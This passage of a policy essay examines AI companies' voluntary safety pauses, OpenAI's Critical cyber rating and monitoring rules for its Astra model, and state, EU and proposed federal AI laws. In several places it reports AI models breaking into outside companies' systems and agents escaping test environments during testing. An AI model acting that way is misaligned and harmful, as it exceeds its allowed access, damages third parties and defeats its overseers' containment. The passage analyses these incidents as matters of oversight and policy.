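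These episodes count against the view that companies never give up anything unless a rule requires it. They are weaker evidence against Karnofsky, who doubted only that a leading company would pause alone for long. Six weeks is a short pause, though Amodei called it "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. It also falls short of the long, costly pause that Zvi said would prove him wrong.

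Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether an outsider could know that the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The two-week rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as research that makes models more capable.

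Securities law provides a partial check. In its share-sale filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A company that misleads investors in such a document can face serious legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. But the filing is evidence only of the delay, and investors have no particular reason to ask whether the company used the time well.

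The cost of the delay is also hard to judge. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches explains that a major index added the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Either way, investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Competitors' reactions would be more informative, but a few days was too short to see them.

### What OpenAI did when a model crossed its line

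OpenAI had a rule in place when it faced a similar decision. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. At that level OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

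OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* originally required safeguards to bring the risk down to "high" before the halt could end. The 2025 rule is less strict, because OpenAI can end the halt by specifying a standard. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee.

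On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Soon afterwards it announced that it "cannot rule out" that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

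OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements and went ahead, but a significant amount of other work remained paused. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

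OpenAI also adopted a new if-then rule. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. This is still a company's internal rule, but like the nuclear rules that held best, it calls for stopping when staff are uncertain.

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical. Ordinary users' requests for more advanced hacking work, such as a demonstration attack, would be refused, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI had said before the launch that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the model listed stronger isolation and encryption among the measures protecting its development work.

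OpenAI arguably kept its rule. In August it had not yet made a final rating, and by the time it did, it had written and applied stricter requirements. But a reader of "halt further development" might have expected OpenAI to stop all work on Astra, which it never did, and no outsider had to agree that the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached this level. It was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

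OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating despite the kind of pressure that Karnofsky had described at Anthropic. That may show integrity, but it also fits Karnofsky's account, because the rating delayed Astra by weeks rather than years. OpenAI controlled the length of the delay, so an honest rating did not commit it to a long one.

Staff also seem to have had some influence. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

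### Laws that hold companies to their own plans

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report on their assessments before releasing a powerful new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, which makes the framework binding even though the company wrote it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, noting that the main developers already followed many of these practices.

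New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. Many companies use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with steps for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable.

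| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

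California's fine is too small to change an expensive decision. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill. If the state caught and fined half of all breaches, the expected fine for breaking a promise would be at most $500,000. Suppose monitoring like OpenAI's added 20 percent to a computing bill of $1 billion. A company that had promised such monitoring and dropped it would save $200 million, or 400 times the expected fine. The EU's maximum for a company with sales of $20 billion would be $600 million, which is large enough to affect such a decision.

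A fine may also hurt a company beyond the money it pays, because customers and courts would take an official finding that it had broken its word more seriously than a blogger's complaint. But the same analysis shows that legislators narrowed some of the incidents that companies must report to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The law also lets California punish a company for ignoring its plan but not for writing a weak one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient".

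Incidents this year showed why reporting duties matter. After questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. In these cases, the public learned the facts partly because a journalist or a victim was already asking questions.

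Enforcement has barely started. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's large fines would not apply to the kind of incident that prompted the planned investigations.

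### One document for the law and another for the public

Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's SB 53 on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to do so. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and says the new framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. OpenAI similarly wrote *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.

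Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, criticised Anthropic for this, calling the compliance framework a weaker alternative that contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". That gap matters because this summer's break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, not through customers' use. Zvi concluded that Anthropic "will do one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'". In a public reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

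There is also a legal reason for having two documents. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while SB 53 defines it with numerical thresholds, and a single document would have to serve both meanings. Companies have another reason, less flattering but not shameful, as the ambition example shows. The threat of a fine encourages them to keep ambitious plans out of the enforceable document.

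In effect, the companies set their own legal minimum and add goals above it. This works well if the minimum is high, but the state can't require a higher one. The promises that would protect people most, such as OpenAI's rule on Critical models, may also be outside the document that the state can enforce. Legislators could close this gap by making every published safety commitment enforceable, but companies would probably respond by publishing fewer.

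### Bills that would require permission

Democrats won control of Congress in November's midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

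Of the three proposals discussed here, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

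The 1962 change in American drug law suggests that it matters whether a regulator can only block a product or must approve it before release. A regulator that can only block must find the danger, justify the order and withstand the company's objections while a release date approaches. Under an approval rule, the company has to satisfy the regulator first. An approval rule for AI might also bring the longer waits and hurried approvals near deadlines seen with drugs.

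In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the overall pace of development. He suggested slowing the pace either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up. He preferred blocking because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. Under his plan, a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted.

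Anthropic's conduct on state law has been less consistent. The company counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting the Roadmap's policy goal. In that document, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic argues that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a rigorous federal regime. Calvin objected that the company had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better, and he wrote in his November essay that a federal law should mainly be a floor. The Roadmap's log marks the policy goal as met and does not mention the draft bill, which became public through a leak.

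A federal regulator, rather than the companies, would make the final judgement, but it would still need to know what to ask. Zvi supports compulsory risk assessments and audits but doubts that anyone knows how to write requirements that a determined company couldn't game. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had legal authority and access, but they still misread the acid on the reactor's lid. Most of the people who could recognise an equivalent warning sign in an AI model now work for the companies that a regulator would inspect.
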